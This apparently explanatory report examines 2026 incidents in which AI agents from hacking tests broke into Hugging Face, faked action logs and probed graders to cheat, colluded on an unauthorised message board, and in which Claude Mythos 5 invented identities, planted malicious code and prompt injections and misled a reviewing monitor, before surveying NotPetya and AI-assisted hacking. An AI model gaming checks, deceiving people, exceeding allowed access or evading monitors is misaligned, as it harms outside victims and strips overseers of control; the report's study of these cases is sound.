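The agents worked out the formula for ExploitGym's flags within hours of setting up the message board. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed the grader would also check whether each agent had used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this check worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

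Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. Many had both labels, so OpenAI's first account was incomplete rather than wrong. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

The agents also faked entries in the records of their actions to make their cheating look legitimate. About 7% of the records contain faked entries, though all the ones the investigators found were small tests. The agents' reasoning was almost always about deceiving the automatic grader rather than people. However, the investigators warn that the AI they used tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about, so it may have described them too charitably.

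### Four causes

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns of misaligned behaviour that contributed to the attack: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. During much of its training, a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing tool, used it to copy the original and received the reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time but had no button for doing so. It took full control of its machine and changed the time.

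OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training may therefore have taught the model to break into nearby systems by rewarding it for doing so. If so, reward hacking, which researchers have often illustrated with computer games, helped cause an attack on a real company. But OpenAI found the trend by reviewing its own records afterwards, and the outside investigators were not asked to examine training.

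The evidence for the role of persistence is clearer. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to end up on the board if OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer, and OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning time than its customers can use.

OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication developed from ordinary teamwork. It trains models to delegate work through an official tool, and they seem to have learned to look for other channels when that tool is unavailable. Erasing the message board in July did not remove this behaviour, because the research model had been training while agents were using the board.

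The agents also picked up goals from one another. One noted that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" to Hugging Face, and paused. Another then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Messages like this may have influenced the agents because they looked like instructions, and the agents did not consistently distrust them.

### Cooperation and sacrifice

The agents divided up the work. One that called itself PHASEONE sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents could veto a plan or ask others to wait. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some signed their messages cryptographically.

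Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. In one experiment, an agent would try to crash the program it was supposed to hack, hoping that an easier version would replace it. If this failed, the agent had almost no chance of passing. Other agents recruited volunteers with little computing time left, and sometimes pressured them. One told a volunteer to go ahead only "if you accept permadeath".

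Agents could also learn things together that none could have learned alone. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it never sees the grader run. Several agents left behind small programs that would report to the board when the grader ran, and one revealed part of the command that starts the grader.

The agents often cooperated clumsily. They overwrote each other's work, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. The agents never found a general way to fool the grader they imagined. Wijk and colleagues warn that the AI they used for analysis may have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were.

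The agents' behaviour is still the best evidence for Karnofsky's premise that copies of an AI would cooperate. They cooperated without being told to, and some helped others to their own disadvantage. But they were mostly copies of one model, facing the same test and obstacle. Their behaviour is much weaker evidence that AIs from different companies with conflicting tasks would cooperate.

The investigators searched all the records for agents that thought about alerting a human to the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, and none of them alerted one. This is a bad sign for any plan that relies on AIs to report one another.

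### Containment or misalignment

One reading of the incident is that OpenAI failed to contain a dangerous test. It asked models to hack, removed their safeguards, gave them impossible tasks and connected them all to a server with flaws. It restarted the test after finding that agents had taken over that server.

OpenAI's later experiments give this reading some support. When it gave models the same software and instructions as its customers' models, their tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says it has since introduced monitoring of models' reasoning that would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

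OpenAI ran these tests itself, and some are preliminary. Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. It would cut the 700 attackers to seven, and a single agent found both the leaked keys and the first way into Hugging Face's servers, though seven agents would have had far less help from others.

The other reading is that the models were misaligned. Poor containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they attacked it. They had been told to use only the specified flaw, and many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

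This was misalignment by the definition used here. It also seems to meet Shah and colleagues' stricter definition, because the agents' written reasoning suggests that many of them knew what they were doing.

OpenAI accepts both readings, but describes the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. The word "rare" is hard to defend, because OpenAI's own agents had been making message boards since May in unrelated training runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic's Claude models also broke into real systems during tests.

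The two readings lead to different remedies. Better sandboxes would be enough if containment were the whole problem, and better training if misalignment were. Researchers say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). But nobody can yet guarantee that training will remove the behaviour, and until someone can, containment will largely determine how much damage a misaligned model does.

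Some people doubted OpenAI's reasons for publicising the incident. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the announcement was "very obviously" public relations first and an admission of fault second. OpenAI benefits when people think its models are powerful. But Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police five days before OpenAI's announcement, without yet knowing whose agents were responsible.

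### Who noticed, and when

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access, and nobody stops them | |
| 11 July | | Agents get into the company's servers |
| 13 July | | The company locks the agents out |
| 16 July | | The company discloses the attack |
| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data is affected | |
| 19 July | An alert leads staff to the agents | |
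| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face keys in the agents' files and contact the company | The company confirms that it has already replaced two of the keys |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | |

The companies connected their investigations nine days after the break-in, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, and about a day after OpenAI's own alert. Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's shared server in its own records, which helped confirm the link.

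An AI system that sorts through security alerts helped Hugging Face catch the agents by flagging the attack. The company then used other AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models for this analysis, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack code, so it had to run GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on its own computers. The attacking agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

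Luck seems to have limited the harm as well. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but think something outside the agents' control shut them down. The attack had already lost most of its strength when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

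### Skill, persistence and intent to damage

The harm was organisational and fell on two companies, a few outside accounts and the people who had to clean up. It was far smaller than the harm from the Jaguar Land Rover attack.

The incident shows that AI agents have the skill to break into a competent technology company. Leaked keys made the first step easier, but the agents also found several previously unknown flaws. They also had a great deal of computing power, as OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and some ran for days. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI services just to study the records. An AI running on rented or stolen computers would struggle to work on that scale.

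The evidence on persistence is mixed. At Hugging Face, the agents still running when the company cut them off put up little resistance. One decided the servers must be overloaded and waited for them to recover. Another told the board that its key no longer worked.

The agents did better at OpenAI. They were back on the internet within a day of the tests restarting, even though staff had just rebuilt the server and closed the route that agents had used to become administrators. On 19 July, they kept making progress for a few hours after the first alert. They read the 956 secrets more than two and a half hours after it, and staff began stopping the tests about three hours after that.

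However, the models were running on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could end the attack by shutting them down. OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to copy their models elsewhere. An AI trying to do national harm would need to survive a shutdown, and this incident gives no evidence that one could. Still, OpenAI did not shut everything down at once. It reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving the research model's family, then found another version still running six days later.

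The agents showed little sign of wanting to cause damage. One that could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's servers decided not to, citing "huge ethical risks". Another had access to somebody's email account and considered using it to ask a researcher for private data. It put the idea to the board, and a fellow agent vetoed it as social engineering. These scruples were selective, since both agents were working from systems that they or others had hacked.

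Agents can cause damage without intending to. The outage at OpenAI on 4 July was a side effect of the agents' traffic. During the attack on Hugging Face, PHASEONE sent agents to check whether they could reset the programs in their test through Hugging Face's systems. They found no way to do this, but if they had, they would have had a reason to tamper with machines that other people might have been relying on.

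An attacker with the same access who wanted to do national harm might have planted malicious code in something that thousands of organisations download from Hugging Face. The agents had no use for this, because it would not have helped them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues were not asked to investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful if it had helped.

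## Malicious code and invented identities: the Claude Mythos 5 incidents

In two separate tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that other people download, which the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not try to do. Anthropic offers this model only to selected organisations. In one of the tests, the model also invented several people to argue for accepting the code.

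### Invented supporters

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading AI models for dangerous abilities. In late July 2026, it was testing seven models on two simulated computer networks, where each model had to break in and find a protected piece of data. To see the most the models could do, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

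According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test in 10 of the 122 runs, taking 19 actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. The agent researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code as a proposed change, and created several false identities, which it used to pressure a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

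It also sent real people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. Elsewhere, it left hidden instructions for any AI system that might read and obey them (prompt injection). One agent posted public offers to work with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse the accounts it was leaving behind. Later agents found and used those accounts.

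The maintainer recognised the code in the main attack as malicious and refused it, despite the invented supporters. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI noticed the unsanctioned activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, an anonymity network the agent was using to get round restrictions on GitHub. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

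AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It also judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

### A package nobody had registered

The other incident happened in one of Anthropic's own tests. The prompt told Mythos 5 to break into a fictional company and stated that the model had no internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the test.

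Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for the fictional company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It reasoned that if it published a package under that name on PyPI, the public site where most programmers get Python software, the company's computers would install it.

To publish on PyPI, Mythos 5 needed an account, and for that it needed an email address. Most email providers required a phone number, and getting one cost money. The model tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, but neither worked. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. It had settled on its plan by about the 70th of its 1,881 actions and published the package at around the 1,400th, so getting past these routine identity checks took about 70% of the run.

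Fifteen real systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials in the process, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour. The model was preparing another when its session timed out.

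Anthropic found three more incidents in tests built by the same firm. In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In one run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. An unreleased research model lost contact with its target when the machine shut down on schedule, then scanned about 9,000 other machines and broke into a company's systems. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off contact with its target and tried to quit, but the command did not work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into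 a stranger's machine and read one person's private information.

### Whether the model knew

Both Mythos 5 incidents count as misalignment under the definition used here. Under Shah and colleagues' stricter definition, a model that sincerely believed its victims were characters in an exercise would have made a mistake, which does not count as misalignment.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic at first called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs the test.) The company said the models could "arguably reasonably" take whatever they found online for part of the simulation, since the prompt had ruled out internet access.

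In September Anthropic corrected this account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude said. It now saw two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could hurt someone.

Mythos 5's written reasoning contains signs of both. Early in the run, it wrote that PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet" and that publishing malicious code there for real would be "NOT okay". One action later, it decided it was probably in a simulation, partly because the computers' date was in 2026, which looked staged to it. When the security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

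To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that it was acting on a real system, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the surrounding context. The copies took 79% of the results as signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for about 1% during the incident.

Anthropic also resampled the run by going back to a chosen point, changing what the model had just seen and letting it continue. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package, adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the test in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as without that evidence.

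The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic added a line stating that the site was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never published the package by its original route. Even then, in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since.

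AISI's investigators found Mythos 5 even harder to stop. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its record of past work with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that attacking was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With 16, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

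The model's answers to questions about the maintainer often relied on bad arguments. For instance, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas an honestly confused model would presumably make mistakes in both directions.

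Five other models, including two from OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 did not, though this may be partly because it more often suspected that the exercise was a test of its behaviour.

The models have a partial defence. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* places the main fault in the supply chain for tests, since one outside firm built all four of the tests in which Claude models went astray. A false statement in the prompt clearly made Anthropic's incidents more likely, but it can't explain the British one, where AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's tools for examining a model's internal state gave weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic calls these results inconclusive.

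Mythos 5 probably did not know, as a human criminal would, that its victims were real. But when it saw evidence that should have made it stop and check, its statements changed much more than its actions. A sincere belief that it was in a simulation is therefore a poor excuse, and that belief would have made no difference to the maintainer.

Biased reasoning can also mislead the systems that watch a model. Anthropic ran the PyPI incident through one of its monitors, an AI that reviews records after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Newer monitors that can block an action before it happens caught the behaviour reliably.

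Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training, but it regrets its choice of which version to release. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on exercises that reward a model for giving up when it meets a legitimate obstacle. It released the other, which staff found more useful. On a later test that scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the released model averaged about 4.1, while a version trained on a broader set of such exercises averaged about 2.8.

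### Simulated reruns with newer models

Two incidents are too few to show how often a model would behave like this, so Anthropic and AISI both built simulations and ran them many times. In Anthropic's version, the model could solve the task only by going outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious code or breaking into somebody else's system. AISI wrote 100 scenarios and tracked how far each model got towards delivering malicious code to an outsider.

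| Model | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Anthropic's rates are higher partly because it counted more kinds of action. Mythos 5 did worst in both simulations, and the two models released after it, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better. Among the OpenAI models AISI tested, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and GPT-5.5 in none.

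These percentages are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. In Anthropic's simulation, another AI plays the outside world and actively tries to bring out bad behaviour, which probably inflates the rates. Nobody knows how often an agent doing real work meets an impossible task with unclear limits. Models that concluded they were in a simulation were also right this time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had said they were in one. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that someone had fabricated the results it was seeing, so its 32% rate is especially hard to interpret.

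Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer Claude models improved, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects better training, while AISI thinks the newer models may be better at recognising when they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of AISI's runs, and the newer Claude models did so far more often. Both explanations could be partly true, and no published experiment distinguishes between them.

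The models also gave different reasons for holding back. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5 mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, such as the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. If those obstacles were what stopped it, the 60% figure could be higher on a network with fewer of them, or for a more skilled model with the same inclinations.

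### How far the tests invited it

The conditions of the real incidents were also unusual. The models ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. According to Anthropic's own tests, those filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The models were given hacking tasks, and none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents initially specified which systems were off limits. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt gave the agent the false impression that it could not succeed within the rules. However, AISI found that some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

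How often a model oversteps depends heavily on the conditions. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and found six in which a model broke into real systems, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five. Most of the runs in Anthropic's search presumably never gave a model both an open connection and a reason to use it, so the low average rate is little reassurance about situations that provide both.

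Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents had different causes but all involved a failure to monitor the tests. Both organisations have since introduced monitoring that can intervene during a run.

METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently, with access to staff and to records from outside the period in question. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR had published no findings on the incidents or the transcripts by early December 2026. Until it does, the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the model, and AISI, which ran the test, although the two worked separately and reached similar conclusions about Mythos 5.

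### What a careful reviewer is worth

The harm was at most organisational, and in the British case AISI found none. The incidents matter more because they show Mythos 5 combining routes. When hacking alone wasn't enough to reach its goal, it turned to deceiving people and tried to trick their AI tools as well. When it needed a phone number, it looked for money. Nobody had told it to do any of this. An AI that can switch between routes doesn't have to be outstanding at any of them, because it can look for the weakest defences.

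In the British incident, an attentive person was not deceived, and that protected one project. But an AI could approach many projects. If it offered malicious code to 1,000 of them and 99 in 100 reviewers rejected it, ten projects would still accept it.

The calculation improves if reviewers warn others. Suppose that the AI approaches one project at a time, and that the first report to the platform ends the campaign:

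chance of a success before the first report = *p* ÷ (*p* + *q*)

Here *p* is the chance that a project accepts the code, and *q* is the chance that it refuses and reports it. If *p* is 1% and *q* is 50%, the AI has about a 2% chance of getting its code accepted by any project before one reports it. But if it loses only one false identity with each report, it can keep trying and expect one success per 100 projects. Careful reviewers therefore protect other projects only if a platform can link the AI's false identities. The agent in the British test was already considering a new identity when somebody challenged it.

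The assumption of 99% may also be generous. Many maintainers, including matplotlib's, are overstretched volunteers. An attacker can look for one who is tired or wants to hand the work over, and supply friendly strangers who say the code looks fine. AI reviewers don't get tired, but they are exposed to hidden instructions like those Mythos 5 left for them.

The two incidents also involved different defences. The open-source project had real users, and a person decided what code went into it. On PyPI, nobody had to approve the package, but it had no users, so only security scanners installed it before the site took it down. To do national harm this way, an AI would have to get its code past the reviewers of software that thousands of organisations rely on, and evade security scanners until those organisations had installed it.

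## How much damage hacking can do: NotPetya and later attacks

AI agents that nobody directed have broken into a few companies and done little lasting damage. People have done far more damage with code alone, and their attacks are the best evidence of how much harm hacking can cause and how quickly victims recover.

### A weapon that left Ukraine

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence attacked Ukraine with a destructive program now known as NotPetya. It looked like ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key. But *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) reports that the program had no way to keep track of the keys, so paying could not bring the files back. The real aim was to paralyse Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices. Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia in February 2018 (Fortune, 2018). Russia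 denied responsibility and noted that the program had infected Russian computers too.

NotPetya began as a supply-chain attack, in which hackers planted a backdoor in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. It then spread between computers without human help. It broke into Windows computers that lacked Microsoft's fix by using EternalBlue, a tool that America's National Security Agency (NSA) had developed and a hacking group had leaked that April. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to computers that did have the fix, so a single computer without the fix could expose a whole network.

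NotPetya spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices. The shipping company Maersk came to a halt, and workers at its terminals in the Port of New York and New Jersey had to use paper documents. FedEx's European subsidiary, TNT Express, could not take or process orders. The drug company Merck stopped production and could not supply vaccines to the American public health agency. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because its computer systems were not fully connected to one another.

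### The $10 billion estimate

The usual estimate of NotPetya's total cost is $10 billion, but sources disagree about who made it. A WIRED list of the largest losses, on the magazine site Zinio, attributes it to the White House. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of attacks on industrial control systems, attributes it to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The White House is more likely, because WIRED got the figure from Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser there. The estimate has no published breakdown, and the six companies on WIRED's list lost only about $2.3 billion in total.

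Crosignani and colleagues reached a similar total by a different method. They found eight listed companies, most of them very large, that reported losses totaling about $1.8 billion. They estimated that these companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits because they could not get goods and services. The combined total of about $9.1 billion excludes companies in Ukraine, private firms and hospitals. But some of the customers' lost business presumably went to competitors, so the world economy lost less than the customers did. Nobody knows whether the White House counted customers' losses, so the two totals may be close by coincidence. The true cost was probably somewhere around $10 billion.

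The study found no significant losses among the eight companies' suppliers, or among the customers of their customers. Direct customers that could switch to another supplier suffered less, and many borrowed from banks to get through the disruption. These protections depend on most of the economy still working. A customer can't switch to another supplier if the same attack has shut that supplier down too, or borrow from a bank that has lost its records.

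### A hard drive from Ghana

Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Its volume fell by only 20% in that time, because staff handled the remaining 80% by hand.

Maersk's recovery nearly failed because NotPetya had wiped almost all of its 150 or so domain controllers, the servers that control who may use which parts of a network. The controllers were meant to back each other up, but that does not work if they all fail together. One copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it before NotPetya arrived. According to WIRED's account, quoted in Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018), the internet connection there was too slow to send the data to Britain, and none of the Ghanaian staff had a British visa. One of them flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague at the airport, who took it to London.

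Other victims took longer to recover. Six weeks after the attack, TNT Express was still doing some of its work by hand, and its customers still faced delays.

### A blackout, a payment system and a theft

In December 2015, hackers from the Russian group behind NotPetya got into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and switched off 30 substations, cutting power to about 230,000 customers. Engineers went to the substations and switched the power back on manually. The blackout was short, but the hackers had spent months inside the companies' networks preparing the attack.

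In February 2024, criminals used a stolen password to get into Change Healthcare, which passes insurance claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. Its owner, UnitedHealth, shut the systems down to contain the attack. Hospitals could not get paid, and some patients could not get their prescriptions through their insurance. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, but the attack cost it about $3.1 billion that year.

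A year later, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. They had tampered with software that Bybit used to approve transfers, so its staff saw a routine transaction on the screen while authorising the theft.

| Attack | Loss | Duration | Evidence of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | Ten days to rebuild Maersk's network; over six weeks of delays at TNT Express | None confirmed |
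| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 | No standard estimate | One to six hours without power | None reported |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | About $3.1 billion to its owner | Weeks for the main services; about nine months for full recovery | None confirmed, but 74% of hospitals in an industry survey reported effects on patient care |
| Bybit, 2025 | About $1.5 billion | Minutes for the theft; about three days to replace the missing reserves | None |

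The last column probably understates the harm, since it is hard to prove that a cyberattack caused a death by delaying a test or treatment. In one of the few acknowledged cases, a London hospital trust said in 2025 that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. Ransomware had disrupted the company that did the testing.

Disruption usually costs victims far more than it earns the attacker. *Cyber security of OT networks* found that across several large attacks, the ransom was typically less than 5% of the total cost. At Change Healthcare it was under 1%. A misaligned AI that wanted resources would therefore do better to copy the Bybit theft. The $1.5 billion stolen there would rent about 86,000 graphics processors for a year at the earlier price of $2 an hour each, though laundering the money would use up part of it. An AI could do more damage by disruption,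 perhaps without meaning to. NotPetya's makers were aiming at Ukraine, but most of the counted losses fell on companies elsewhere.

### Hacking with AI

Skilled people carried out all four of these attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a campaign in which AI did most of the work. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a handful of the attempts succeeded.

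The operators told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. In one typical sequence, it worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

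Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators did the rest, which included choosing the targets and deciding when to break in and what to steal. They also had to check everything Claude reported, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work.

Some security researchers doubted the account because Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces that would let others confirm it. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in Claude appearing powerful, but it reported that Claude made things up, which a company promoting its product would have had little reason to do. The basic claim that an AI could run much of an intrusion has become easier to believe since AI agents broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing them.

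Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was a further advance, more clearly in exploiting software flaws than in finding them. Exploiting a flaw means working out how to use it to take control. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of them of exploitation, and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

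The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

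A test is also easier than a real attack if nobody is defending the network. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. However, the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, according to the journalist Tom Quinn.

Criminals and spies have meanwhile done a lot of hacking with weaker models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers cases from the previous eight months, and none of the hacking in it involved a Mythos model. In one case, hackers linked to Russia targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Their AI agents tested the group's malicious programs against security products and rewrote any detected program until it got through. In another case, suspected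 members of the criminal group ShinyHunters took about 34 hours to copy more than 2,100 sets of access tokens (which let software log in without a password) belonging to over 40 companies. AI agents did nearly all of the work.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes two Chinese undergraduates from the same report, whose AI agents found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A shortage of skilled hackers used to limit how many such operations could run at once, and AI is removing that limit. In a separate review of 832 accounts it had banned for misuse, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they organised their AI agents rather than for their technical skill.

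These cases were mostly theft and spying, so they don't show how much destruction the same agents could cause. NotPetya spread around the world in hours without AI, but AI could add the ability to adapt. NotPetya had two fixed ways of moving between computers and stopped where neither worked, whereas an AI agent could look for a third. But a leading model is much too large to run on most of the computers it might infect, so the agent would have to control the attack from elsewhere, and defenders could try to cut the connection.

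### Patches, backups and the outages of November 2026

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws first. In October 2026, AI helped uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The next month, a startup used AI to help find a flaw in Java, which many large companies depend on, and Oracle, which owns Java, released a fix. But a fix protects only those who install it, and attackers can study it to work out what flaw it repairs, which puts anyone who delays in more danger than before. Google has reported that hackers use AI to study new fixes in this way (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

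Installing fixes in a hurry can itself break things. A run of outages in the United States in November 2026 drew attention to this risk:

- Microsoft's email and office services failed for almost 24 hours from 12 November, by the company's own timing in EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026).
- On 13 November, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Airlines cancelled about 12,460 flights, not all of them because of the fault.
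- On 16 November, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments, including some at other banks.
- On 17 November, a classified NSA network went down, and so did some of Apple's services.

The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on installing fixes after the PHP warning, but this doesn't explain the others. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that Microsoft traced its failure to a defect it had introduced in July, combined with heavy traffic and some capacity already offline. The FAA's trouble appeared during work on a new router. Hanson also notes that no federal agency has published an account of the outages as a group, and that the board set up to review major cyber incidents has had no members since January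 2025. The evidence against a common cause is therefore mostly each organisation's explanation of its own failure.

The outages show how far one fault can spread when many people depend on the same service, and how fast skilled staff can repair it when nobody is working against them. The FAA's engineers had to find a faulty process and switch it off, but an intelligent attacker might have noticed the repair and broken something else.

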